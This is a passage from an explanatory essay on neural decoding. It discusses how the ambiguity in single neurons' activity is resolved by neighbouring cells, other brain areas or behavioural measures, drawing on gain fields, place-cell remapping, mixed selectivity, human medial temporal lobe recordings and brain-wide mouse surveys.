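p(x | r) = Σ_c p(x | r, c) p(c | r)

Here p(x | r, c) is the probability the decoder would assign to content x given both the local pattern and the circumstance, and p(c | r) is the probability of each circumstance given the pattern alone. If the pattern makes one circumstance nearly certain, the sum reduces to a single term and the decoder needs no further context. In each case, we therefore look for the nearest evidence about c, which may be in the same few cells, a few millimetres away, in another brain area, or outside the brain.

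### Gain fields

Some neurons in the parietal cortex, at the upper back of the brain, respond to a visual stimulus at a particular place on the retina, while the direction of gaze scales the response up or down. Andersen, Essick and Siegel described these *gain fields* in monkeys in 1985. The firing rate is roughly a product:

r = g(e) f(x)

where x is the position of the stimulus on the retina, e the position of the eyes, f the cell's tuning and g its gain.

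Suppose a cell fires at up to 40 spikes a second, and its tuning is a bell curve centred on 0 degrees with a standard deviation of 10 degrees. A rate of 20 spikes a second could come from a stimulus at 0 degrees at half gain, a stimulus 11.8 degrees to either side at full gain, or many combinations in between. Measuring the rate more precisely would not show which combination produced it.

A second cell with the same gain but different tuning does help, because the gain cancels in the ratio of the two rates:

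r₁ / r₂ = f₁(x) / f₂(x)

If the second cell's tuning has the same shape but its centre is 10 degrees to the right, the three cases look like this:

| What makes the first cell fire at 20 | Rate of the second cell | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Best position, half gain | 12.1 | 1.65 |
| 11.8 degrees to the right, full gain | 39.4 | 0.51 |
| 11.8 degrees to the left, full gain | 3.7 | 5.35 |

For these two cells, the position in degrees is x = 5 − 10 ln(r₁/r₂). The decoder can then divide r₁ by f₁(x) to get the gain, which carries information about where the eyes are pointing. Together, the two cells therefore provide some information about both position and gaze, even though the activity of either cell alone confounds them.

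Noise makes the position estimate less precise. In the half-gain case, the cells would fire about 10 and 6 spikes in half a second. If the variance of each count equals its mean, the error in the logarithm of the ratio is about √(1/10 + 1/6), or 0.52, which corresponds to 5 degrees of position. A hundred such pairs with independent noise would reduce the error to half a degree. Real parietal cells also differ in how their gain depends on gaze, so a decoder has to solve for gaze and position together. This requires more than two cells, but they can all come from the same area. A camera pointed at the eyes would also supply the gaze direction, with no extra electrodes.

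### Surrounds and prediction errors

The receptive field of a neuron in V1 is the small part of the visual scene where a stimulus can make it fire. Stimuli just outside the receptive field evoke no response on their own, but they can change the response to a stimulus inside it. They usually reduce that response, especially when both stimuli are stripes running in the same direction. The same firing rate can therefore come from a high-contrast striped patch surrounded by more stripes, or from a fainter patch on a plain grey background.

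A common model of such effects divides each cell's input by the pooled input of many cells:

rᵢ = dᵢ² / (σ² + Σⱼ dⱼ²)

where dᵢ is the drive to cell i and σ a constant. Two cells with the same denominator behave like the pair with the same gain, and the ratio of their rates depends only on their own drives. That is often enough to read the orientation of the stripes in the centre. Reading their contrast takes an estimate of the denominator as well, and the cells whose receptive fields cover the surround can provide one. V1 maps neighbouring parts of the scene onto neighbouring tissue, so these cells usually lie within a few millimetres. Some of the suppression reaches V1 through feedback from higher areas, but a decoder can find out what is in the surround without recording that feedback.

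Predictive coding, a family of theories about how cortex works, implies a more serious ambiguity. Higher stages send predictions down, and lower stages send up the error, the difference between the actual input s and the prediction ŝ:

e = s − ŝ

Rao and Ballard showed in 1999 that a model built on this principle reproduces some surround effects. The middle of a long stripe is easy to predict from its surroundings, so a cell that signals the prediction error responds weakly to it.

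An error cell firing at 10 spikes a second might reflect an input of 30 with a prediction of 20, or an input of 15 with a prediction of 5. If the cell is silent, there may be nothing to see, or the higher stages may have predicted the input exactly. Someone who recorded only error cells could measure surprise but could not tell what was surprising or expected. To recover the input, the decoder must either add the prediction to the error or find cells that carry the input directly.

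The prediction comes from a higher area, which in a human brain may be centimetres away. But several versions of the theory put error cells in the upper layers of cortex and cells that carry the current estimate in the deeper layers of the same patch. If they are right, a probe through the full depth of the cortex would pass both. This distance is inferred from the theory and has not been measured, and neuroscientists still disagree about whether cortex has separate error cells at all.

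Activity in higher areas can also make a lower area's patterns easier to decode. *Predictions enable top-down pattern separation in the macaque face-processing hierarchy* reports that predictive cues made the patterns for different faces more separable, even early in the monkey's face-processing hierarchy. The paper attributes this to feedback that carries the well-separated patterns of higher face areas down to lower ones. If so, a decoder that uses recordings from only the lower area still benefits from activity in the higher area, provided that its codebook includes faces seen with and without the cues.

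The task affects later neural activity more than early activity. According to *Neural representations of visual categories are dynamically tailored*, higher visual areas process the differences between categories within about 150 to 200 milliseconds, whatever the task. From about 250 milliseconds, the current task modifies the patterns, probably through feedback. For example, the patterns for birds and other animals became easier to tell apart when people sorted the pictures into narrower categories. A codebook built from the early part of the response should therefore lose less accuracy when the task changes than one built from the later part.

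### Place cells in a new room

Place cells in the rat hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, fire when the animal is in a particular place. In another room, the same cell may fire in a quite different place or not at all. Neuroscientists call this change *remapping*. If a cell fires when the rat is by the north wall in room A but beside the door in room B, its firing doesn't stand for a single place, so a codebook built in room A would give the wrong location in room B.

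Other place cells can identify the room. Suppose the first cell fires both at the north wall of room A and near the door of room B, but a second cell fires only at the first of these two places. When the first cell fires, you can then determine both the room and the position by checking whether the second cell is active.

We can roughly estimate how many cells this takes in general. If each cell has a 10 per cent chance of being active at any given place and the maps of the two rooms are unrelated, the chance that a cell distinguishes a particular place in room A from one in room B, by being active at only one of them, is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18 per cent. The chance that 60 cells all fail to distinguish the two places is 0.82⁶⁰, about seven in a million. Even if room B has a hundred places to rule out, the chance that any of them produces the same pattern is below one in a thousand. Real cells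 sometimes fail to fire when they should or fire when they shouldn't, so a real decoder would need more cells, but they would all still be in the hippocampus.

In a 2011 study, Jezek and colleagues suddenly switched the lights that rats used to tell which of two familiar boxes they were in. For a few seconds afterward, hippocampal activity sometimes flickered between the two boxes' maps. The researchers could tell from the recorded cells which map was active within single cycles of a brain rhythm, each about an eighth of a second long. The rat stayed in one place throughout, so these changes were visible only in its neural activity.

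### Mixed selectivity

Gain fields and remapping are special cases of something more general. A neuron has *mixed selectivity* if its response depends on several variables at once. For pictures of red or black circles and squares, let x be 1 for red and 0 for black, and let y be 1 for a circle and 0 for a square. A cell's average rate can then be written

r = b + a₁x + a₂y + a₃xy

If a₃ is zero, the selectivity is linear, meaning that colour and shape each add a fixed amount to the response, whatever the other one is. If a₃ is not zero, the effect of colour depends on the shape, and the selectivity is nonlinear.

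Let x be 1 for red and 0 for black, and let y be 1 for a circle and 0 for a square. A linear cell with firing rate r = 5 + 10x + 10y fires at 15 spikes a second for both a red square and a black circle, so its rate alone can't distinguish them. A second linear cell with r = 15 + 10x − 10y fires at 25 for the red square and 5 for the black circle. The sum of the two rates gives the colour, and their difference gives the shape.

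Nonlinear cells are harder to label, but they allow a simple decoder to do more. Suppose a decoder has to separate red circles and black squares from red squares and black circles. This is the agreement problem from earlier, with colour and shape in place of the two cells. For any weighted sum L of linear cells,

L(red circle) + L(black square) = L(red square) + L(black circle)

so no threshold can have both members of one pair above it and both members of the other below it. Adding a single cell that fires only for red circles makes the separation possible. The four pictures can form two pairs in three ways, by colour, by shape or by agreement. Linear cells allow a linear decoder to make two of these divisions, and the extra cell gives it the third.

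A review by Churchland, Fusi and several colleagues distinguishes whether mixing is linear or nonlinear from whether the population is categorical. In a categorical population, cells form groups with similar response profiles, perhaps one for colour and another for shape, whereas in a category-free population each cell has its own mixture. If cortex were mostly categorical, an experimenter could label a cell by its group and expect the label to be informative. If it were mostly category-free, step 1 of the argument would hold for nearly every neuron.

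### Forty-three regions of mouse cortex

*Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, by Posani, Wang and colleagues (preprint November 2024, *Nature* July 2026), is the broadest test so far. It used recordings from more than 14,000 units (cells as separated by their spike shapes) in 43 regions of the mouse cortex. The recordings came from the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium whose members all train mice on the same task. A mouse turns a wheel to centre an image on a screen and receives a reward, according to The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*.

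The researchers built a response profile for each neuron, describing how its activity depended on sensory, cognitive and movement variables. They then looked for clusters of similar profiles, first within single regions and then across the whole cortex.

Within regions, clusters were rare and appeared only in primary sensory areas. Across the cortex, however, the profiles formed groups that followed the anatomical connections between regions. A single neuron's profile could be used to identify its region with surprising accuracy, according to Columbia's Zuckerman Institute in *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*. Posani compares this to a map of voters, where whole districts lean one way but contain a mix of opinions. An electrode's location therefore gives a decoder some information about the likely content, but doesn't identify what each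 cell represents.

Posani and colleagues measured what whole populations can separate using *shattering dimensionality*, the fraction of all the ways of dividing the experimental conditions into two equal groups that a linear decoder can make. For the four coloured shapes, the fraction would be two thirds with linear cells alone and 1 with the nonlinear cell added. The test gets harder with more conditions, since eight conditions can be divided into equal halves in 35 ways. The fraction was close to its maximum in every region they studied. Regions with less clustering also had higher-dimensional activity, meaning that more independent directions were needed to describe how their patterns varied.

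These results support step 1 for single neurons over most of the mouse cortex. Columbia's Zuckerman Institute also concludes that any one variable is hard to decode from an individual neuron but can be decoded from a population. However, each of these populations came from a single region, so resolving the ambiguity of a typical neuron in this task required other neurons from its own region but none from the other 42 regions.

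Two groups of conditions can be linearly separable even if a decoder often mistakes one for the other on a single trial, so a near-maximal separability score doesn't mean that the decoder recovers nearly all the information. The conditions all came from one fairly simple task, and Fusi, one of the senior researchers, told The Transmitter that neurons might respond differently in more emotional, real-world situations.

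The activity of a local population can carry information about the circumstances of a movement. *Shared striatal neurons exhibit context-specific dynamics for internally and externally driven actions* studied the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex, while animals made the same kind of movement either after a cue or at their own pace. A decoder could tell cued trials from self-paced ones, and its accuracy rose gradually as the researchers added neurons. The cells most useful for decoding movement were no more useful than others for decoding the circumstances. Activity along the combination of cells that predicted movement looked similar in both cases, so a decoder could read the movement and its circumstances separately from one recording.

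### Human cells that change with the task

Experimenters can record single neurons in people only in unusual medical situations, mostly when surgeons have implanted electrodes to find the source of epileptic seizures. The electrodes often reach the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, the amygdala and some neighbouring cortex. Recordings there provide evidence that some cells' responses depend on the circumstances, while others respond the same way across them.

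*Single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly shift representations* (Donoghue, Cao and colleagues, 2023) describes five patients who did two very different tasks in a row. In the first, they watched a stream of pictures and pressed a key when one repeated. In the second, they steered through a virtual beach to four treasure chests in turn and tried to remember where each item had been. Some sessions used faces and others used objects. The researchers followed the same cells from one task to the next, 1,173 in all, though some may have been counted again in later sessions.

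Some cells that responded to pictures in the viewing task also responded to the items in the chests. Others varied their firing in the game with the serial position of the chest, that is, whether the patient was heading for the first, second, third or fourth. The numbers in parentheses show roughly how many cells would do both by chance if responses in the two tasks were unrelated:

| Pictures used | Cells responding in the viewing task | Of these, also responding to items in chests | Of these, also varying with serial position |
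|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 102 | 31 (18) | 18 (16) |
| Objects | 69 | 15 (7) | 17 (9) |

The overlap between picture and item responses is well above chance in both versions, but the overlap with serial position is above chance only for objects. Donoghue and colleagues interpret this difference as a change in what the cells represent, and distinguish it from mixed selectivity, in which a cell responds to several features within the same task.

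The evidence for a change of content is weaker than that description suggests. A cell counted as responsive to pictures if its firing changed when any picture appeared, so it may not have represented anything specific in the viewing task. That task also had no chests, so it could not show whether the cell's firing would have varied with their order there. The cell may have had mixed selectivity all along, with only some of its variables present in each task. Whether or not the content changed, someone who built a codebook in the viewing task would misread some of the cells during the game.

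Neural responses to language depend on context in a different way. Massachusetts General Hospital's *Study Discovers a 'Brain Thesaurus' That Lets Neurons Derive Meaning* (2024) describes an experiment by Jamali and colleagues, who recorded up to a hundred neurons at once while people listened to sentences and short stories. Some cells were more active for words about actions, such as "ran", and others for words with emotional connotations, such as "happy". Certain cells also responded differently to words that sound the same, such as "sun" and "son", and their activity anticipated the most likely meaning based on the rest of the sentence.

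This dependence on the sentence makes the cells useful to a decoder meant to identify meaning. As with the smudged E, the context has already shaped the response. The team could use a relatively small number of neurons to predict the general meaning of words as people heard them.

Work on speaking points to a similar division of labour between cells. In *Mapping the neuronal building blocks of human language with language models*, Cai, Kfir and colleagues (2026), largely the same group, studied neurons during natural language use. According to PsyPost's *Neuroscience breakthrough uses AI to uncover the cellular building blocks*, only about 2 per cent of the recorded cells encoded grammar and meaning at the same time, but the cells as a group captured the combination accurately.

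### Human cells that keep their response

The best-known human single neurons are *concept cells*, each of which responds to a particular person, place or thing across very different pictures of it. The usual example is a cell that responded to the actress Jennifer Aniston. If such a cell fires in the same way regardless of what the subject is doing or remembering, it closely resembles Barlow's selective neurons and Kurzweil's APPLE axon.

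Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*. They recorded 737 units in the hippocampus and amygdala of nine patients over 21 sessions. In each session they chose two people or places that had made some cell respond, and put each into two short stories. In one story the patient meets Jackie Chan at the Iguazu Falls at Christmas, and another places Chan in a different setting. The patients learned the stories and then retold them aloud.

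Thirty-three units responded more to one of the two people or places during learning, and only one of these also responded differently to the two stories. Rey and colleagues could examine 22 of the 33 during retelling, when the picture of the person was no longer on the screen, and none of these differed between stories. None of the 704 other units responded significantly differently to the two stories during learning. Rey and colleagues also ran equivalence tests to check for positive evidence that two responses were the same. In at least 95 per cent of the cases without a significant difference, the responses were statistically equivalent.

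A decoder that used every recorded unit in a session identified the person or place 84 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It identified the story 46 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. When choosing among all four stories, it was right 39 per cent of the time, close to the 42 per cent expected if it identified the person or place 84 per cent of the time and then guessed between the two matching stories.

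The average session had only about 35 units, so these results can't exclude story information elsewhere in the hippocampus. They do show that the cells encoding the person did not also have to encode the story. A decoder could use the same mapping from neural activity to person in both stories to identify who the patient was thinking about.

Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, looked for neurons that represent context. They recorded 3,109 neurons from 16 patients. Each trial began with one of five questions, such as "Bigger?", "Like better?" or "Last seen in real life?", which served as the context. The patient then saw two pictures (the content), one after the other, and chose the one that best answered the question.

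One cell fired for a picture of a biscuit, whatever the question. Another fired for every picture, but only on trials that began with the question "Older?". In total, 597 neurons distinguished the pictures, and 524 of these showed no significant effect of the question. Two hundred neurons distinguished the questions, and 127 of these showed no significant effect of the picture. Only 50 neurons responded to particular combinations of picture and question, such as a train when the patient had to pick the brighter image. That is more than the roughly three expected by chance, but under 2 per cent of the neurons recorded.

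Because the two groups are largely separate, a decoder can read one with little information about the other. When Bausch and colleagues pooled cells across sessions, a linear decoder identified the picture, out of four, more than 99 per cent of the time. It did equally well when they trained it on trials with some questions and tested it on trials with others. The pooled decoder identified the question, out of five, 87 per cent of the time, and 76 per cent when tested on pictures it had not been trained on.

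Pooling leaves out any noise the cells might have shared. In single sessions, with an average of about 63 neurons, accuracy for the individual questions was only 23 to 30 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. A recording of that size contains some evidence about the circumstances, but often too little for a decoder that needs to know them.

The researchers could decode the question above chance in the hippocampus, the amygdala and both neighbouring cortical areas they studied. The hippocampus gave the best results and had the highest share of question-sensitive cells, at 9.4 per cent. The question had disappeared from the screen before the pictures arrived, but the pattern it had evoked partly returned while the patient looked at them. A decoder given only the activity recorded during the picture can therefore still recover something about the earlier question.

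Bausch and colleagues also found signs of how the brain may link the two groups. After the experiment had paired pictures with questions, picture cells in the entorhinal cortex tended to fire about 40 milliseconds before question cells in the hippocampus, a pattern that was absent beforehand. The evidence comes from 40 pairs of cells in six sessions, only three of which, from two patients, showed a significant effect individually. The University of Bonn (2026) says the mechanisms still need testing outside the clinic, and an important next step is to see whether disrupting the interaction prevents people from retrieving the right memory.

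### Species, region or task

Rey and colleagues favour a difference between species as the reason their results contrast with the many reports of rodent and monkey hippocampal cells whose responses change with the surroundings or the task. They suggest that language gives the human hippocampus inputs closer to the meaning of a stimulus than to its appearance. This is possible, but the experiments differ in more than species. A rat that enters another room has a new space to move through, whereas a patient who hears another story about Jackie Chan is still in the same hospital bed. Rey and colleagues say that the same or similar experiments should be run in different species before anyone compares the size of the effect.

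Brain region explains part of the pattern, because primary sensory areas in the mouse contain groups of similar cells that other areas lack. But region can't explain why the human studies of the medial temporal lobe disagree, since those by Donoghue, Rey, Bausch and their colleagues all included the hippocampus and amygdala.

The task seems to affect cells' responses more than the story does. Changing the story altered one of 33 cells (3 per cent), while changing the question altered 73 of 597 picture cells (12 per cent). When the activity changed from watching pictures to navigating, only 22 to 30 per cent of the picture-responsive cells responded to the new items. Roughly, the more the patients had to do differently, the more the cells changed. The gap between the first two figures could be partly luck, because even if the true rate were 12 per cent, a sample of 33 cells would include at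 most one context-sensitive cell about 8 per cent of the time.

The studies also chose their cells differently. Rey et al. and Bausch et al. first screened about a hundred pictures for strong responses, which favours selective and dependable cells. Donoghue et al. accepted any cell whose firing changed reliably when pictures appeared. Some of the apparent conflict between fixed and flexible neurons may come from comparing cells chosen in these two ways.

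"Context" also means different things in these studies. Bausch and colleagues used what they call interactive context, a question that determines how the person should process the picture. They distinguish it from independent context, such as the background or the room, which the brain may store alongside an item without processing the item differently. Their results do not show how human cells would respond to a real change of surroundings. None of these experiments tests the slower changes in tuning that can happen over days.

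Brain scans of people show context effects in the hippocampus, but Rey and colleagues suggest that these could be compatible with stable single cells. If one group of cells stands for a person and other groups stand for places, then meeting that person in two places activates the same person cells but different place cells. An fMRI voxel containing all of these cells would give different readings for the two meetings, even though each cell still stood for the same thing. If so, some of the context dependence in the scans comes from merging many cells into one number, and a finer recording of the same small volume would remove it.

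## What activity in other brain areas adds

In most of those cases, the activity that resolves an ambiguous pattern is in the same area as the pattern. But steps 2 and 3 of the whole-cortex argument require that other areas determine the content, and that those areas depend on further areas in turn. Testing this requires recordings from many areas.

### Colour, motion and a rule in six monkey areas

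For *Cortical Information Flow during Flexible Sensorimotor Decisions* (2015), Siegel, Buschman and Miller recorded simultaneously from six areas of monkey cortex. Three of the areas are mainly visual (V4, MT and the inferior temporal cortex), two help control eye movements, and the last is prefrontal cortex. In each trial, a grey shape indicated whether to report colour or motion, and then the monkeys saw red or green dots moving up or down. They looked left to report green or upward motion, and right to report red or downward motion. According to MIT News' *Uncovering a dynamic cortex*, the researchers sampled 2,694 sites using 108 electrodes.

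The task contains a real case of step 2. When the dots are green and moving up, or red and moving down, both rules give the same answer. For the other two displays, the answer depends on the rule. If all combinations of colour, motion and rule are equally common, knowing colour and motion perfectly gives half a bit of information about the correct answer, and knowing the rule adds the other half bit. A decoder that reads only the dots therefore needs context to identify the correct answer every time.

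That context was available in the visual areas. Information about the rule appeared early in V4 and the inferior temporal cortex, and a later, sustained signal about the rule travelled from frontal and parietal cortex back to visual cortex. The frontal areas may well have caused the later signal, but a decoder with electrodes in V4 can pick it up once it arrives. The researchers found significant information about every variable in all six areas, at different strengths and times.

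A signal can be "significant" here, meaning reliable over many trials, and still be far too weak to read on a single trial. Miller told MIT News that information is generally distributed all over the cortex, but six areas are limited evidence for a claim about the whole cortex.

### The mouse brain during a decision

Neuropixels, probes with many recording channels, made much wider surveys practical. In *Distributed coding of choice, action, and engagement across the mouse brain*, Steinmetz, Zatka-Haas and colleagues (2019) recorded 29,134 neurons in ten mice and assigned 22,458 of them to one of 42 regions, many of them beneath the cortex. The mice turned a wheel to indicate which of two striped patterns had the higher contrast, and held it still if neither appeared. When the contrasts were equal, the experimenters rewarded left and right turns at random. The same picture could therefore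 come before a left turn, a right turn or no turn, so the researchers could separate neural activity related to seeing, moving and choosing.

For each neuron, the researchers fitted a sum of response curves: six for patterns of different contrast on either side, one for any turn of the wheel, and one for the difference between left and right turns. They then removed one kind of curve and checked whether the sum fit held-out data less well. The analysis covered only activity before the movement began.

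Every region had neurons whose firing could not be explained well without the movement curve. Most of these neurons fired equally for turns in either direction. Neurons whose firing required the visual curves to explain were mostly in classical visual areas, with some in frontal cortex and deeper structures. Neurons selective for turn direction were rare. The researchers found them in frontal cortex, the basal ganglia, part of the thalamus and several midbrain structures, but not in primary visual cortex.

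If a left turn, a right turn and no turn are equally likely, a decoder needs 1.58 bits to identify the mouse's response. A perfect signal about whether the mouse will move supplies 0.92 bits. The direction of the turn accounts for the other 0.67 (the figures don't quite add up because of rounding). An area without a choice signal can't supply those 0.67 bits directly, however many of its cells the decoder has.

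Visual cortex could still provide an indirect clue to the choice, because the mice usually turned the correct way. With a single high-contrast pattern, they made the wrong turn on only 1.7 per cent of trials. But that clue disappears when the two contrasts are equal, and a second recording site would then help a great deal. Any of the choice regions might do, without first identifying where the decision began, because the timing of the choice signal was statistically indistinguishable between frontal cortex, the striatum and the midbrain.

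But the mapping from neural activity to turn direction would differ between those regions. In the midbrain, 53 of the 54 choice-selective neurons preferred turns toward the side of the body opposite the neuron, while in the forebrain, 19 of 48 preferred turns toward the same side.

*A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, published in 2025 by the International Brain Laboratory, extended the survey to 621,733 neurons in 279 areas, using 139 mice in 12 laboratories. Signals about the visual stimulus appeared briefly in classical visual areas and then spread to midbrain and hindbrain regions that also encoded the choice. Activity related to the coming movement was present almost everywhere, and responses to reward were also widespread. *Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* similarly reports signals about the lick throughout the brain,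 based on recordings from 51 regions in mice that responded by licking when a moving pattern changed speed.

These maps fit the whole-cortex claim, because if nearly every area carries a signal about an upcoming movement, the activity of any one area depends on events that involve the whole brain. But they also suggest that a decoder that only needs to know whether the animal is about to move could use almost any of those areas, and the others would mostly repeat the same information. Posani and colleagues' finding that populations within single regions could separate nearly every grouping of task conditions also fits with this redundancy.

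The maps can't measure this repetition, however. The International Brain Laboratory used 699 probes, about five per mouse, and combined the results across animals. Such a map shows where a variable is present. To measure conditional information, which is what one area adds to another on the same trial, an experimenter has to record both areas together. The comparison should also hold the number of cells constant, by adding a hundred neurons from the second area in one test and a hundred more from the first area in another. If the decoder improves equally in both tests, the improvement came from having more neurons rather than from the second area in particular.

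### Movement behind the noise

The stimulus, the movement and the choice leave much of a neuron's activity unexplained. Steinmetz and colleagues' model predicted the average responses of two example neurons well, but it explained 50 per cent of the variance across individual trials for one and 14 per cent for the other. For many neurons, it explained little of this variance.

Some of the remaining variation is related to movement rather than noise. Musall, Kaufman and colleagues (2019), in *Single-trial neural dynamics are dominated by richly varied movements*, found that mice performing a task make many movements the task doesn't require, and that these account for much of the trial-to-trial variation in neural activity. *Facemap*, which presents a method for tracking a mouse's face, summarises evidence that the best predictors of a cell's activity may be whisking, sniffing or grooming,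 in combinations that vary from cell to cell.

Suppose a cell in a mouse's visual cortex fires at 10 spikes a second for picture A and 14 for picture B, and running adds 6 to either rate. At 16 spikes a second, the picture is probably A if the mouse is running and B if it is standing still. Someone who ignores running will treat the extra spikes as noise and often choose the wrong picture. The decoder needs to know whether the mouse is running, but a treadmill sensor would provide that without recordings from other brain areas.

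The population may also remove the ambiguity by itself. Recordings of more than 10,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex found that activity varied in many independent ways even without a stimulus, partly in step with the animal's behaviour, and that the same signals extended across the forebrain. A visual stimulus did not interrupt this activity. Its effect came on top, along different directions in the space of possible patterns. In its simplest form the arrangement is

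r = s a + m b + noise

where r lists the rates of all the cells, s is the strength of the stimulus signal, m that of the movement signal, and a and b are the patterns that the two produce across the cells. A decoder can choose weights w that give zero when applied to b, so that movement no longer affects its estimate of s. If a and b are at right angles, this costs nothing. If the angle between them is φ, the decoder keeps a fraction sin φ of the stimulus signal, which is 87 per cent at 60 degrees and only 17 per cent at 10 degrees.

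No such weights exist for a single cell, because its activity can vary only along one line. Much of the apparent need for distant context in single-neuron data may therefore disappear when the decoder can use a few hundred neighbouring cells. The decoder still has to learn b, which requires training data in which the animal moves.

Movement signals can be strong without distorting visual signals. *A Standardized Nonvisual Behavioral Event Is Broadcasted Homogeneously across Cortical Visual Areas* examined fidgets, which are brief startle-like movements, in mice passively watching visual stimuli. Across all visual areas and layers in the data, 47 per cent of neurons were significantly active together with fidgets, but the fidgets did not alter the neurons' visual responses.

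It is less clear how far these findings extend to people. *Activity in primate visual cortex is minimally driven by spontaneous movements* reports electrode recordings from three early visual areas in two macaques, along with video of their faces and bodies. The monkeys often fidgeted, and activity in their visual cortex varied with their movements, but little of that variation remained once the analysis accounted for how the movements changed the image on the retina. An eye tracker might therefore help a decoder of human vision more than electrodes in motor cortex would.

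A fly's brain is small enough for a microscope to image much of it at once. *The spatial and temporal structure of neural activity across the fly brain* describes how every cell in a large volume of the brain was imaged while flies ran, flailed or groomed. Most neurons became more or less active with running and flailing. The activity that remained after accounting for behaviour was high-dimensional and belonged to small clusters of neighbouring cells. A decoder could estimate the behaviour-related activity from nearly any sample of neurons, but to estimate the remaining activity it would need cells from the right cluster, even if it had recordings from the rest of the brain.

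### Task complexity and the number of neurons

Gao and Ganguli argued in 2015 that the number of neurons researchers need to record grows with the complexity of the task rather than the size of the brain. Their argument starts from the dimensionality of the activity, which is the number of independent directions in which it varies.

Suppose a monkey reaches in different directions, and each reach lasts 600 milliseconds. Neural activity changes smoothly, so nearby directions and nearby moments produce similar patterns. If the reach has to turn by about 90 degrees before the pattern becomes clearly different, the full circle contains about four distinguishable directions. If the pattern takes 150 milliseconds to change clearly, the reach contains four distinguishable moments. The whole experiment can then produce only about 4 × 4 = 16 different patterns. In general, the task complexity is roughly

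(T₁/τ₁) × (T₂/τ₂) × … × (T_K/τ_K)

where T is the range of each task variable and τ the distance over which the activity stays similar. Dimensionality can't be much higher than this product, whether the brain contains a million neurons or a hundred billion.

The second part of the argument is that a random sample of neurons preserves the distances between patterns fairly well if each of those directions involves many neurons. The required sample size grows in proportion to the logarithm of the task complexity and the inverse square of the acceptable error. Squaring the complexity would therefore double the number of neurons needed, and halving the error would quadruple it.

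This explains how a hundred electrodes in a monkey's motor cortex can give a sensible picture of reaching. But for the argument to hold, the signals must be widely spread. If a content depends on a small group of cells, like one of the fly's clusters or a missing module of grid cells, a random sample may contain none of them. Gao and Ganguli's theory also describes activity averaged over repeated trials, whereas a decoder usually gets a single noisy trial.

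Nobody has listed the variables in a freely wandering thought. Ten variables with four distinguishable values each already give 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million, so the limit on dimensionality is too high to matter much in practice.

In 2024, Manley and colleagues reported imaging up to a million neurons across the mouse cortex at nearly the same time. They counted only dimensions of activity shared between separate groups of neurons, which excludes noise private to single neurons. The number of these dimensions kept rising as they included more neurons, with no sign of levelling off. About half of the variance lay in 16 dimensions related to the mouse's behaviour, and the many others had no immediate connection to behaviour or sensory input.

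The two results are compatible because Gao and Ganguli set a limit for activity during a restricted task, while Manley and colleagues measured everything the cortex was doing, mostly without a task. An experimenter who wants to know which way a monkey is reaching can ignore the dimensions that don't vary with reaching, but those dimensions are harder to dismiss for someone who wants to read any thought at all, because some of them may carry contents that no experiment has tested. They may also reflect processes that maintain the network and carry no content in any useful sense. The recordings don't distinguish these possibilities, and I(X;C|R) is undefined until somebody specifies X.

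The number of neurons needed to predict how activity will develop also depends on the timescale. In a simplified model by Dinc and colleagues, the error in estimating how fast a hidden signal grows or decays is proportional to the signal's timescale. It is also inversely proportional to the square root of the number of recorded neurons, as long as they are a small fraction of the network. A process ten times slower would therefore need a hundred times as many recorded neurons for the same accuracy.

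### Predicting neurons from other neurons

Two models from 2026 measure how much information neurons carry about one another. In *OmniMouse*, Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026) trained the larger model on recordings of more than 2.3 million neurons from the visual cortex of 73 mice, along with the videos and pictures the mice saw, their running speed and measurements of their eyes. They hid different parts of these data during training, so that a single model learned to fill in whichever part was missing.

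In the tests, the model had to predict one second of activity in 3,072 neurons. The scores below are single-trial correlations between predicted and recorded activity, for a version of the model with 80 million parameters.

| Evidence given to the model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Neural activity from the previous second | 0.25 |
| 256 other neurons, over the same period | 0.29 |
| Previous second and the video | 0.34 |
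| 256 other neurons and the video | 0.37 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance a linear fit would explain, so even the best of these correlations corresponds to about 14 per cent. Some of the remaining variance is noise that no model could predict, and the researchers did not correct the scores for it. The current model's limits also account for some of it, since its predictions improved as the training data grew from 8 sessions to 323.

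The researchers also varied the number of context neurons from 16 to 2,048. Predictions kept improving as the context grew, even when the model had the video too, so the other neurons evidently carry information about a cell's activity that the video doesn't. In the comparison of model sizes, which used 1,024 neurons, gains were minimal beyond 80 million parameters. All the context neurons were in visual cortex, at most a few millimetres from the cell, so these results do not test what frontal or motor areas would add.

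Willeke and colleagues also decoded behaviour from the neural activity alone. The decoded values correlated with the true values at 0.80 for pupil position, 0.76 for pupil size and 0.75 for running speed. These variables are among those that affect how visual neurons respond, and a recording from visual cortex is enough to estimate them well. For this part of the context, step 3 therefore does not require going outside visual cortex.

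In *Implicit Behavioral Decoding from Next-Step Spike Forecasts at Population Scale*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) used recordings that Steinmetz and colleagues made with several probes across the mouse brain. Their model receives half a second of spikes from all the neurons in a session and predicts each neuron's spike count in the next 50 milliseconds. To test how much it relied on relations between neurons, they shuffled each neuron's activity in time independently and ran the trained model again. Each neuron kept its overall distribution of rates but lost its timing relative to the others. The average correlation between predicted and actual activity fell by 48.4 per cent over 18,881 neurons, and by more than a quarter in 38 of the 39 sessions.

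They conclude that links between neurons provide about half (48 per cent) of the model's predictive power. That seems too strong. In one description of the test they shuffled only the other neurons' activity, but in another they shuffled every neuron's, which would also have scrambled the recent history of the neuron being predicted. A model trained on normal activity may also do badly on shuffled activity because it was not trained on such data. Training a second model on each neuron's own history alone would give a fairer estimate of how much the other neurons add. The test also did not separate neighbouring neurons from those in distant regions, so the 48 per cent can't be credited to other brain areas.

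A cell can help predict another neuron's activity without helping to decode what the animal is seeing. A cell that copies the neuron, for example, predicts it perfectly but gives the decoder no new information, whereas the untuned neighbour described earlier does help. Either cell would improve a model like these two, and the improvement would not show which kind of cell produced it.

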